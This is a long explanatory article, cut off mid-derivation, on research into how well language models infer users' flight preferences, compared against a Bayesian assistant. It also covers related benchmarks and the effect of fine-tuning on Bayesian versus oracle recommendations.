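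Finally, the researchers tested base models, the text-predicting networks that are trained further to make chat assistants. This further training can weaken a base model's abilities, but the base version of Gemma 2 9B scored 36% when shown always-correct examples, the same as the chat version under the same conditions. The researchers report similar results for the base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

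Direct accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% across variations in prompt, format, length and model version. This is good evidence that Gemma 2 9B's failure wasn't caused by one particular prompt. It is weaker evidence about language models in general, because the variations focus on one of the two models that gained nothing from the user's choices. A model that learns something from them, such as Llama 70B, might have benefited more from chain-of-thought prompting or a longer conversation. The cause of Gemma's failure is also unknown. Poor inference may not be the only cause, since Gemma scored only 38% even when the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's estimates of the user's preferences.

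### Assumptions the models start with

A model that learns little from a user's choices probably relies instead on assumptions about travellers from its training text. Qiu and colleagues looked for such assumptions by asking Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro about the user's preferences before the user had made any choice. The answers, as probabilities over the same five-point scale, serve as the models' stated priors.

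Gemini's prior is fairly spread out and favours cheap, short and early flights, much as one would expect of real travellers. Gemma's prior puts a high probability on "no preference" for departure time, duration and price, and its only lean is towards fewer stops. Some of this difference may come from how the priors were measured. The researchers can read the probabilities of the five ratings from the network's output for open models such as Gemma, but they have to prompt Gemini for percentages.

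Gemini's prior fits van Steenkiste and Linzen's explanation that models without special training tend to assume everyone wants the cheapest option. Gemma's stated prior doesn't, but Qiu and colleagues warn that it may differ from whatever drives Gemma's recommendations. There is some reason to think it does, because Gemma scores around 60% on simulated users whose preferences match those that real people report, and most of those people prefer cheap flights.

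Models therefore do much better for some users than for others, which the 37% average doesn't show. These differences stay about the same size over all five rounds, unlike the Bayesian assistant's. A model that serves a user badly at the start probably still does at the end.

To test whether the prior explains these differences, the researchers measured how far each user's weights lay from the average weights under Gemma's stated prior, on a scale from 0 to 2. They fitted a line predicting accuracy after five rounds from this distance. The coefficient was −10.46, so accuracy fell by about ten percentage points for each unit of distance. For the Bayesian assistant, the coefficient was about 1, so distance from its prior made almost no difference. Both coefficients are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

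Gemma does worse for users whose preferences differ more from its stated prior. But that prior is close to neutral on every feature except stops, so the trend may mostly reflect poor performance for users who like stopovers. The Bayesian assistant is also an imperfect comparison, because its uniform prior has an average weight of zero on every feature. A user who wants cheap flights and the mirror-image user who wants expensive ones are therefore equally far from that prior, and no user's preferences can run opposite to it.

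The March 2025 version of the study gives a better idea of how much a wrong prior should lower accuracy. In that version, the Bayesian assistant started from a prior elicited from a language model, apparently Gemma, although all 624 users were still equally common. Its accuracy was 52% after one round and 77% after five, compared with 58% and 81% when it starts from the uniform prior. The test seems not to have changed between versions, since Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored the same in both.

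The wrong prior lowered the Bayesian assistant's accuracy by six percentage points after one choice and by four after five. The gap narrowed because the user's choices can rule out even the preferences that the prior favoured. Gemma's accuracy stayed at 37% over the same five rounds. Its prior may well determine which users it serves best, but a biased prior alone can't explain the lack of improvement.

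## Whether the fault lies in inferring preferences or in acting on them

To make a good recommendation, an assistant has to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices and then apply them to three new flights. Direct accuracy measures only the combined result, so Gemma 2 9B's 37% could reflect poor inference, poor use of what it inferred, or both. Qiu and colleagues separated the two steps by asking each model about the user's preferences and having a program choose a flight based on the answers.

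### How the researchers elicit beliefs

After a round, the simulated user asks about one feature at a time, for example "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The human participants used the same scale, on which 3 means no strong preference. For the open models, the researchers take the probability of each of the five digits being the next piece of text and rescale these probabilities to add up to one. They keep these questions out of the main conversation, which might otherwise affect later recommendations.

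GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro have to write out a percentage for each rating instead. In a sample answer about price, the percentages for ratings 1 to 5 are 70, 10, 15, 5 and 0. The ratings correspond to the five possible weights from −1 to 1, so the average weight on price is

0.70 × (−1) + 0.10 × (−0.5) + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = −0.725

The program calculates an average for each feature and applies the Bayesian assistant's choice rule to the four averages. Belief-based accuracy is how often the flight chosen this way is the user's favourite.

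Gemma's belief-based accuracy was 48% with the digit probabilities and 41% with written percentages. Because the method affects the score, the figures for GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini may be too low compared with those for the open models.

### What the independence assumption can hide

Four separate answers contain no information about how the user's preferences for different features are connected. To get a probability for a complete reward function, the researchers treat the features as independent and multiply:

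P(θ) ≈ P(θ₁) × P(θ₂) × P(θ₃) × P(θ₄)

They consider this a strong assumption and warn that it may not fully capture a model's beliefs. As in the eight-user example, multiplying separate probabilities can give a nonzero probability to combinations of preferences that the user's choices have ruled out.

This doesn't distort belief-based accuracy, because multiplying leaves the average weights unchanged and the choice rule uses only those averages. But it means that belief-based accuracy tests only the averages. A model that puts all its probability on the user not caring about price will produce the same recommendations as one that splits its probability evenly between a strong preference for cheap flights and an equally strong preference for expensive ones.

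The measure also doesn't depend on how strong the beliefs are. Suppose a model gives a 4% chance to a mild preference for cheap flights, a 2% chance to a mild preference for short ones, and the rest to "no strong preference". The average weights are −0.02 on price and −0.01 on duration. The program ranks flights exactly as it would for weights of −1 and −0.5, even though anyone reading the model's answers would think the user was almost indifferent. Belief-based accuracy is therefore a generous measure, especially for Gemma, whose stated prior puts a high probability on "no preference" for three of the four features.

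### Stated beliefs compared with recommendations

The table shows the results after five rounds. Agreement is how often the model's own recommendation matches the flight the program chooses based on the model's stated beliefs.

| Assistant | Direct accuracy (%) | Belief-based accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 48 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 47 | 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 34 | 21 |
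| GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 50 | 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 57 | 53 |
| People | 47 | 45 | 42 |

Four of the five models do 6 to 11 percentage points better when the program chooses, so their answers about the user contain information that their recommendations don't reflect. The exception is Qwen, whose belief-based accuracy is about what guessing would give, so there is no sign that it inferred anything useful.

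If a model's recommendations were unrelated to its stated beliefs, the two would still match about a third of the time, and Llama's match no more often than that. The program, which works from Llama's stated beliefs, is right on 47% of option sets, but it and Llama can both be right on at most 32%. So on at least 15% of option sets, Llama's stated beliefs point to the user's favourite but Llama recommends something else. Qwen's recommendations match its stated beliefs only 21% of the time, which is below chance, so they tend to go against those beliefs, for reasons that are unclear.

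Human participants are inconsistent too, since their ratings lead to the flight they recommended only 42% of the time. The program does slightly worse with those ratings than the participants did. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because they gave a single rating per feature and couldn't express uncertainty. Their ratings did become more accurate from round to round.

Even when a program makes the choice, the best model reaches only 57% accuracy, compared with 81% for the Bayesian assistant using the same rule. The remaining gap must come from the beliefs or from the way the researchers elicited them. Gemma's inference looks poor. When the researchers extended the conversation to 30 rounds, its belief-based accuracy fell from 48% to 43%, despite six times as much evidence. The information gain under Gemma's stated beliefs also correlated only weakly with the gain under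 the Bayesian assistant's. In one conversation with a user whose preferences were far from Gemma's prior, its stated beliefs kept giving high probabilities to reward functions that the user's choices had ruled out. The independence assumption may explain part of these last two results.

### Giving Gemma the preferences

To test how well Gemma acts on preferences, Qiu and colleagues wrote the Bayesian assistant's posterior into the conversation. For each feature, Gemma received the five ratings with a probability for each, in lines such as "3: I have no strong preference, 97.6%". It only had to apply these estimates to the new flights.

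| Source of the preferences | Gemma recommends (%) | Program chooses from Gemma's stated beliefs (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma's own inference | 37 | 48 |
| The Bayesian assistant's estimates, in words | 38 | 62 |

The supplied percentages contain all the information the choice rule needs, so a program that applied the rule to them would score 81%, apart from rounding. Gemma scored 38% with the same percentages. Better inference barely helps Gemma while it remains this weak at choosing. Giving it better estimates raised its accuracy by one point, letting the program choose raised it by 11, and doing both raised it by 25.

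Low accuracy on this task therefore doesn't by itself show that a model infers preferences poorly. A model could infer preferences as well as the Bayesian assistant and still score 38% if it applied them as badly as Gemma does. Similarly, accuracy that stays level over five rounds doesn't prove that a model's beliefs stayed the same. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to form and update probabilistic beliefs. This is probably true of Gemma, but the belief-based results support it much better than the direct scores do.

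The program's score of only 62% is odd, since Gemma could have copied the supplied ratings. The reason may be that Gemma copied them with too much confidence. If the supplied percentages for price were 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10, the average weight would be −0.25. A model that answered "1", the most probable rating, with near certainty would have an average close to −1, giving price about four times its proper influence. The published results don't show whether this happened.

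### Whether the wording was at fault

Gemma may have failed to use the preferences because of how Qiu and colleagues presented them, which they acknowledge may not have been the best way. Twenty percentages in four lists are an unusual description of a traveller, and a small model might do better with a sentence like "I want to leave early and would rather not spend all day on a plane". The estimates also appear as the assistant's own earlier statements instead of as instructions from the user, which may have made them easier to disregard.

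Gemma used some of the information in the lists, since its belief-based accuracy rose from 48% to 62%. But the rating questions use the same phrases as the lists, so Gemma could answer them by finding the matching line, without working out what a preference for cheap flights implies about a $190 fare. So it's unclear whether Gemma is bad at weighing four features against each other or just bad at using preferences written as percentages. A better prompt might fix the second problem. Until someone tries plainer wordings, 38% is best treated as the result for one format and one small model from 2024.

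Models might also have difficulty with other wordings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the priorities researchers gave language models through personas with those that best explain the models' choices. The models' choices matched the assigned broad priorities more reliably than the assigned numerical balance between them. In the flight task, that balance matters whenever one flight is cheaper and another is shorter. But a model that got only the broad priorities right should still score well above 38%, so imprecise trade-offs can't fully explain Gemma's result.

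A model's stated beliefs may also have little to do with how it recommends flights. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) warns that language models often give plausible verbal reports that are causally disconnected from their internal computation. Gemma may work out an answer about price only when the user asks for one. That would fit Tsvilodub and colleagues' finding that its activations contain almost no readable trace of the user's preferences. In that case, it would be misleading to say that Gemma knows the preferences and ignores them. But this can't explain the result with supplied preferences, because the estimates were already in the text when Gemma made its recommendation. Adding Gemma's own estimates had a similar effect, raising belief-based accuracy to 53% and leaving direct accuracy at 38%.

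### The same gap in other tasks

Researchers have found similar mismatches elsewhere and call them the "knowing-doing gap" or "belief-action gap". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies them in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown payoffs. The models calculate a score for each action in their written reasoning, so the researchers can check separately whether the calculation identifies the best action and whether the model takes it.

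Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured the gap in a grid world where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each situation. They then calculated how much expected value each move lost compared with the best move under those beliefs. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to move at once and 0.27 after it had reasoned in words, even though the decoded beliefs became less precise. This suggests that reasoning can help a model act on its beliefs, although asking Gemma 2 to reason step by step raised its direct accuracy only to 39%. However, the inferred values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after it, so some of the apparent gap may be error in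 those values.

The two faults need different remedies. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) recommends better support for inference when a model misjudges its situation, and better ways of eliciting actions when it judges correctly but acts badly. To measure how much bad actions reduce performance, it argues, researchers need a reference program that has no information the model lacks. The Bayesian assistant has no extra information about the individual user, since it sees only the user's choices, but it starts with exact knowledge of how users choose.

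### Letting a program choose

The belief-based test could also serve as a remedy, with the model stating its beliefs about the user and a program choosing the flight. This would have improved four of the five models without any training, but made Qwen slightly worse because the program would have relied on Qwen's bad beliefs. Qiu and colleagues add that such hybrids are easier to interpret and may be more robust. For instance, a traveller could see that the assistant thinks price hardly matters to them, and correct it.

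Other hybrids rely more on the program. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model proposes factors that might affect an outcome and supplies rough probabilities, and a Bayesian network (a program that calculates how probabilities depend on one another) produces the final estimate. The paper reports that these estimates are 30% better than those language models give directly.

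On the flight task, it makes little practical sense to have the model infer preferences and a program choose the flight. This hybrid scores at most 57%, while a program that does both scores 81%. The hybrid would be more useful if the evidence about a traveller came from casual remarks or old emails, which are hard to turn into a likelihood, but the flights were still easy to compare by number.

Even then, the program needs a fixed list of features, a value for every option on each feature, and a rule for combining those values. In the web shopping task that Qiu and colleagues also use, products have free-text descriptions, and users want things like a bed with memory foam and solid wood, or gluten-free food. Someone would have to define features for each of 100 product categories before a program could choose. Otherwise, the language model has to apply the preferences itself, and Gemma fails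 at that step even when it receives the Bayesian assistant's estimates.

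## What other tests and newer models show

The flat scores on the flight task come from models released in 2024 or early 2025. A search in October 2026 found no results on this task for reasoning models (those trained to write out long reasoning before answering) or for any of the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The latest paper on the task, by Tsvilodub and colleagues, again uses small models from 2024.

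The closest test is in *Value of Information* (2026), where Dong, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a record of a user's choices from five rounds of flights, with eight features per flight as in FlightPref, and asked which of three new flights the user would prefer. They were studying when an assistant should ask the user a question before recommending, so they subtracted a penalty from each recommendation's score for every question asked. They didn't vary the number of past rounds or include a Bayesian assistant, so their results can't show how well the two models update their estimates of a user's preferences. The best evidence on newer models comes from other tasks in which a model must infer something hidden as it gets more information.

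### Coins, where small models do update

The simplest such task is a coin that lands on heads at an unknown rate. If every rate is equally probable at first, the Bayesian estimate after n flips with h heads is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

so seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or 67%.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested several small open models, including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. All of them initially favoured heads. Telling base models how often the coin landed on heads hardly helped, and they generally still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Showing them actual flips worked better. Just three flips clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, although even after 100 they did not fully match the coin's actual probability of heads.

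The researchers also switched from a coin with 75% heads to one with 25% heads after 50 flips, and looked for a Bayesian program that would reproduce the models' estimates. One program matched some of the estimates almost perfectly. Before counting a new flip, it multiplies its old counts of heads and tails by a number γ slightly below 1, so older flips count for less and less. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

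Neither explanation works for the flight task. A biased prior lowers the Bayesian assistant's score there by only a few points, and mild forgetting would have little effect over five rounds. With γ = 0.9, for example, the first choice would still count about two-thirds as much as the fifth (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

Llama 3.1 8B learns from coin flips, but seeing four more of a user's flight choices raises its accuracy by only two points, so how well it updates depends on the task. Coin flips are probably easier because a model can get close to the right answer by repeating words in proportion to how often they have appeared. This doesn't work for flights, because flight 2 is a different flight in each round. Even if a user picked flight 2 in three of the last four rounds, the assistant still has to work out what those flights had in common.

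*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also used coin flips to test seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them a reasoning model. Each model saw 100 flips, one per turn of a conversation, and the paper treated the probability it gave to heads on the next flip as its estimate of the coin's bias. The larger models distinguished more clearly between coins with 25%, 50% and 75% heads, but their estimates often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. The smaller models' estimates tended to stay too close to 50%.

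Some of the small models' error came from receiving the flips over several turns of conversation, since their estimates changed visibly when they received the same flips in a single prompt. The flight task also takes place over several turns, so the format may cause some of their errors there too.

### From a belief about the user to a prediction

A second task in BayesBench is closer to flight booking. Samanta and colleagues used real film ratings to construct four types of user. They gave the models each type's average rating for every film, with neutral labels in place of the titles. They then showed each model 50 ratings from a new user, one at a time, and repeatedly asked it which type the user was and how the user would rate a film not among the 50.

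They compared both answers with those of a Bayesian program by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

distance = ½ Σ |p_model − p_Bayes|

The table gives the average distances multiplied by 100, so 0 is a perfect match and 100 means no overlap.

| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the new rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
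| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

Larger models are generally better at inferring the type, though still far from the Bayesian program. Samanta and colleagues conclude that better inference doesn't reliably lead to better prediction. In fact, in both model families, the rating forecasts get steadily further from the Bayesian ones as the models grow.

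The right-hand column may largely measure overconfidence, so the larger models haven't necessarily learned less about the rating. Suppose that the Bayesian program gives one to five stars the probabilities 5%, 10%, 25%, 40% and 20%, for an average of 3.6 stars. A model that is certain of four stars is at a distance of 60. A model that gives every rating 20% is at a distance of 25, even though it has learned nothing and its average, 3.0, is further off. Overconfidence would also fit the larger models' behaviour with coins. The Bayesian program also had an advantage, since it had information about how each type's ratings were spread out and the models had only the averages.

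When they asked for the rating, the researchers also tried naming the type the model considered most probable. This helped some models, but the gains were modest and uneven. On the flight task, Gemma's recommendations hardly improved when the conversation included its own estimates of the user's preferences.

The same gap appears in a medical task, in which simulated patients describe their symptoms and some exaggerate or play them down. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true reporting style. But their error in judging how urgent the case was stayed roughly level from turn to turn. They seemed to identify anxious patients without allowing for exaggeration in their complaints. Telling a model its own best guess about the patient reduced the error for several of the medium-sized and large models.

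Tsvilodub and colleagues cite BayesBench as evidence that pretrained models often fail at this kind of reasoning. The final predictions support that claim, but the larger models do learn something about the hidden user, which is more than we would expect from small models' flight scores.

### What extended reasoning changes

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. In its game, one of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable each round, and then names the biased one.

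Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A button that has shown red twice and green once has a relative weight of 1.8 × 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.648, against 1 for each untested button. Its probability of being the biased one falls from 25% to 0.648/3.648, or about 18%, so a player who only counts reds would get this wrong.

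The best possible player wins 67.8% of games on average, and random guessing wins 25%. The 46 people who completed the study won about 61%, and the best language models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

Models gained more from extra evidence when they could reason longer before answering. With extended reasoning, their win rate was 40 percentage points higher in 15-round games than in 2-round games. The gain was about 11 points for models limited to a short chain of thought, and about 3 for models that had to answer with a single token. The single-token result resembles the flight task, where most models also answered without reasoning and gained little from seeing four more choices.

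These groups contain different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. But the researchers also ran eight models at both low and high reasoning effort. To isolate inference, they compared each model's final answer with an ideal program's answer after the same button presses. High effort reduced the loss from poor inference by 10.9 points on average. When GPT-5 reasoned little, the button it named after 15 rounds had a 52% probability of being the right one, given what the model had seen. Extended reasoning raised this to 80%.

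Reasoning helped much less with deciding which button to press, reducing that loss by 3 points. Every model was worse than people at this decision. This weakness wouldn't matter on the flight task, where the assistant can't influence the evidence it sees.

A reasoning model could therefore do much better on flights than the eight models Qiu and colleagues tested. But the button game is easier than the flight task. It has four possibilities instead of 624, and a player who knows which button is probably biased only has to name it, whereas an assistant that knows a traveller's preferences still has to compare three flights.

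### When the user states the preference

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models use a preference that came up earlier in a conversation. Its benchmark, PrefEval, contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later request. For example, a user might say they dislike jazz and, after some unrelated conversation, ask what to do in New Orleans. Each preference has three versions, in which the user states it outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options the assistant offers, or mentions it in passing during a longer conversation. The second version is the closest to the flight task, although it involves one preference and a single exchange instead of four weights and five rounds.

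The results below are for stated preferences about restaurants, with ten turns of other conversation before the request. In the "reminder" condition, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the user's earlier preferences.

| Model | Follows the preference without a reminder (%) | With a reminder (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 |
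| o1-preview | 50 | 98 |

These models didn't need to infer anything, but two of them almost always ignored the preference. Their low scores aren't comparable with the 33% for guessing on the flight task, because Zhao and colleagues designed each request so that an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. The improvement from a one-sentence reminder matters more, because it shows that Gemini could find and apply the preference but usually didn't do so unprompted. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the table, did best both with and without the reminder. After 300 turns, it still scored 98% with a reminder, while the other two scored 5% or less.

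Forgetting to consider preferences is unlikely to be the main problem on the flight task. The simulated user's opening message and corrections already remind the model to consider them, yet Gemini 1.5 Pro reaches only 51%. All the models in PrefEval date from 2024 or earlier, so its low scores may not hold for current assistants.

### Written reasons and typical users

Language models seem to do better when they have a written description of the user's preferences. Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, compared predictions from such descriptions with collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings or choices of many users. The text-based predictions were substantially better for new users and remained competitive as the record of their behaviour grew. The best predictions combined both methods with a table of features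 that a language model extracted from the text.

This doesn't contradict the flight results, because written descriptions can supply information that choices alone leave out. A choice seldom shows which feature decided it, and Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) call this a fundamental challenge for learning preferences from choices in *From Weights to Words*. A traveller who writes "I have to be there before lunch" has given the reason, so the system has much less to infer and mainly has to understand the sentence. Collaborative filtering is also easier to beat than the Bayesian assistant, especially with new users, about whom it has little data.

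Results also depend on which users are tested. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes an experiment in which GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

A model can agree with a person more often than another person would, without knowing anything about that individual. If 70% of people prefer one of two stories, two people chosen at random will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always picks the more popular story will agree with a random person 70% of the time. Knowing what most people want helps with real users, and Gemma's accuracy of around 60% on flight users with realistic preferences probably reflects this. The flight task removes this advantage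 by making every preference as common as its opposite. A model could serve most travellers fairly well and still fail those with unusual tastes, who depend most on the assistant learning from their choices.

### Where the tests agree and conflict

The flight task, BayesBench and PrefEval all suggest that models don't fully use what they can infer or have been told about a user. Guiomar and colleagues can't test for this, because their task only asks the model to name the biased button, not to act on that inference. Their results show that reasoning improves inference, and o1-preview's results on PrefEval suggest that reasoning may also help a model act on a known preference. None of these tests shows a reasoning model both inferring a preference and acting on it.

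Results on model size conflict. Larger models do better on the flight task, and in BayesBench they infer more about the user but make less Bayesian forecasts. Gupta and colleagues found that size made little difference with coins, but they tested this on Pythia, an older family of text predictors with at most 12 billion weights. The conflict between the flight results and BayesBench may come from the scoring. Direct accuracy counts only the top recommendation, so overconfidence doesn't lower a model's score if it ranks the right flight first. BayesBench compares all the probabilities, so a good guess can score worse than no guess if the model is overconfident.

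Human performance varies just as much. In the button game, people covered about 84% of the distance between guessing and the best possible score, but on the flight task only about 29% of the distance between guessing and the Bayesian assistant. The button players took part in a live competition and played 100 games each, while the flight participants worked online for about eight minutes, so effort and practice may explain some of the difference. Weighing four features at once is probably also much harder than tracking four buttons.

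A reasoning model would face the same difficulty. Working through all 624 reward functions in words would be slow, but the model could rule out preferences one feature at a time, or write the Bayesian program itself if it could run code. The flight test has only five short rounds and a set of multiple-choice questions, so it would be easy to measure how close a reasoning model comes to 81%.

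## Fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations

No prompt or format that Qiu and colleagues tried on Gemma 2 9B raised its direct accuracy above 39%. Training the model on example conversations in which an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user worked better. Gemma's accuracy after five rounds rose to 61% when the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user wanted, and to 76% when the examples used the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, many of which were wrong. Surprisingly, the Bayesian assistant's recommendations made better training data despite these errors, and the reason is only partly understood.

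### The training procedure

The researchers generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 simulated users, for a total of 6,240 conversations and 31,200 recommendations. The conversations follow the same format as the test, and the assistant always replies with a sentence such as "The best option is Flight 2".

During training, the network reads a conversation and gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. The loss, which training reduces, measures how little probability the network gave to the text that actually comes next:

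loss = −log p(next piece of text | conversation so far)

Qiu and colleagues computed the loss only on the assistant's words, so the network receives the flight lists and the user's replies as input but isn't trained to predict them. The assistant's sentence is always the same apart from the flight number, which is a single digit. Once the network has learned the wording, nearly everything left to learn is that digit, which serves as the training label.

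The researchers updated all of each network's weights, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) of 2 × 10⁻⁶. They went through the training data once in batches of 128 conversations, making one adjustment per batch, or about 49 in total. This took about an hour per model on four Nvidia H100 chips. They trained only Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B because they lacked the computing power for the larger models, and they repeated each training run three times with different random seeds.

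### Two teachers in the same conversation

Qiu and colleagues use the term "oracle teaching" for fine-tuning a model on the recommendations of an oracle, an assistant that always names the user's favourite. Bayesian teaching uses the Bayesian assistant's recommendations instead. Neither method includes the user's preferences in the training text.

In round 2 of the eight-user example, the Bayesian assistant recommends D, the best option under three of the four remaining reward functions. The user, who wants short, cheap flights, replies that D is incorrect and that it prefers E. In the oracle's version, the assistant recommends E and the user confirms it.

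The oracle's label, E, is right for this user, but D is the best conclusion from the user's first choice. A network trained on the oracle's label therefore has to give an answer that it can't infer from the conversation so far.

Across the five rounds, the Bayesian assistant recommends a flight the user doesn't want roughly 40% of the time, so about 12,500 of its 31,200 labels are wrong. Most of these errors come in the early rounds.

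### Accuracy after training

The table gives direct accuracy on new option sets.

| Assistant | After round 1 (%) | After round 5 (%) | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Gemma, oracle-tuned | 50 | 61 | 11 |
| Gemma, Bayesian-tuned | 57 | 76 | 19 |
| Llama, original | 36 | 38 | 2 |
| Llama, oracle-tuned | 48 | 62 | 14 |
| Llama, Bayesian-tuned | 57 | 75 | 18 |
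| Qwen, original | 37 | 37 | 0 |
| Qwen, oracle-tuned | 43 | 53 | 10 |
| Qwen, Bayesian-tuned | 55 | 68 | 13 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 | 23 |

All six fine-tuned models improve as they see more choices, while the original models hardly do. Bayesian-tuned Gemma closes 39 of the 44 points between it and the Bayesian assistant, and Qwen closes 31. Bayesian-tuned Gemma and Llama are one point behind the assistant after a single choice, but five or six points behind after five choices. They seem to use one choice almost as well as the assistant does, but to be worse at combining several.

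Using a statistical model, Qiu and colleagues estimate that Bayesian teaching improved on the original models by 38.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.1 to 45.9) and oracle teaching by 24.0 (16.6 to 31.4). The difference between the two teaching methods is also significant within each of the three model families (p < 0.001), and results varied less between repetitions under Bayesian teaching.

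After Bayesian teaching, all three models markedly outperform the stronger untrained models and the human participants. The paper makes this claim for fine-tuning in general, but oracle-tuned Qwen, at 53%, is only two points above Gemini 1.5 Pro and below the 58% that Llama 70B reaches without training on the task.

Fine-tuning also made accuracy depend less on who the user is. Original Gemma's accuracy fell by about ten points for each unit of distance between the user's preferences and the model's stated prior. After either kind of fine-tuning, that distance made almost no difference. For the user who wants early departures and, less strongly, short flights, Bayesian-tuned Gemma named the favourite flight in all three option sets mentioned earlier, including the one where that flight wasn't the cheapest.

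### Agreement with the Bayesian assistant

The Bayesian-tuned models recommend the same flight as the Bayesian assistant about 80% of the time. Tsvilodub and colleagues retested the Gemma models and found a Bayes accuracy of 84% after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle teaching.

Most of oracle-tuned Gemma's disagreements with the Bayesian assistant are mistakes. A low Bayes accuracy isn't necessarily a fault, since a model could disagree with the assistant by recommending the flight most likely to be the user's favourite. But such a model would score at least as high as the assistant's 81%, and oracle-tuned Gemma scores 61%. The two disagree on roughly 31% of option sets, and the 20-point difference must come entirely from those sets, so Gemma can be right where the assistant is wrong on at most about 6% of all option sets.

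### The same users in training and testing

All 624 simulated users appear in both the training conversations and the test set. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe the test set as held out from fine-tuning, but only its conversations were held out.

Memorising the training conversations wouldn't help a model much. There are more than ten billion ways to draw three flights from 3,993, so the model will almost never see the same set of options twice. It also can't look up a user, because only the choices identify the user. But it can learn from training what users are like in general, which the Bayesian assistant's program specifies from the start.

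The comparison with the Bayesian assistant is therefore fair, but the flight results don't show how well a fine-tuned model would serve a user whose reward function was missing from the training data. The researchers could easily have tested this by leaving 100 of the 624 users out of the training data. The results probably wouldn't have changed much, because a user with a weight of −0.75 on price chooses much like users with −0.5 or −1. The researchers' tests on hotels, shop products and flights with other features are more demanding in this respect.

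### What the models learned to do

To measure belief-based accuracy, a program chooses the flight. This measure helps to show whether the models became better at inferring preferences, applying them, or both. The table gives the results after five rounds, and its last column shows the agreement between the model's recommendations and the program's.

| Model | Direct accuracy (%) | Belief-based accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
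| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, original | 37 | 48 | 46 |
| Gemma, oracle-tuned | 61 | 64 | 76 |
| Gemma, Bayesian-tuned | 76 | 72 | 81 |
| Llama, original | 38 | 47 | 32 |
| Llama, oracle-tuned | 62 | 66 | 77 |
| Llama, Bayesian-tuned | 75 | 72 | 81 |
| Qwen, original | 37 | 34 | 21 |
| Qwen, oracle-tuned | 53 | 36 | 36 |
| Qwen, Bayesian-tuned | 68 | 36 | 35 |

After Bayesian teaching, Gemma and Llama stated much more accurate beliefs about the user's preferences, even though no training conversation asked about a preference, and their recommendations mostly followed from those beliefs. Both models now choose three or four points better than a program that chooses from their stated beliefs. Using the program looked helpful for the original models, but it would make the trained models' choices slightly worse.

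After Bayesian teaching, Qwen recommended flights rather well, an improvement of 31 points, but its answers about the user's preferences remained close to useless, unlike those of Gemma and Llama. Qiu and colleagues suggest that questions about preferences may draw on the same internal representation as the recommendations in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen.

### Why wrong guesses might teach better than right answers

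van Steenkiste and Linzen explain that the researchers expected the Bayesian assistant's best guesses to teach a model to maintain uncertainty, and they compare the method to distillation, in which one system learns by imitating another. But the labels contain no measure of uncertainty. The Bayesian assistant's "D" looks the same whether D has a 40% or a 95% chance of being right. Many forms of distillation pass on the teacher's probabilities as well, and this one passes on only the final answer.

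In theory, it is the oracle's labels that should teach a network about uncertainty. Suppose that many training conversations contain the same record, with A chosen in round 1 and D, E and F on offer in round 2. Three quarters of the users with this record want D and one quarter want E, so the oracle's labels occur in these proportions. If the network gives D a probability of q and E a probability of 1 − q, its average loss is

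−¾ log q − ¼ log(1 − q)

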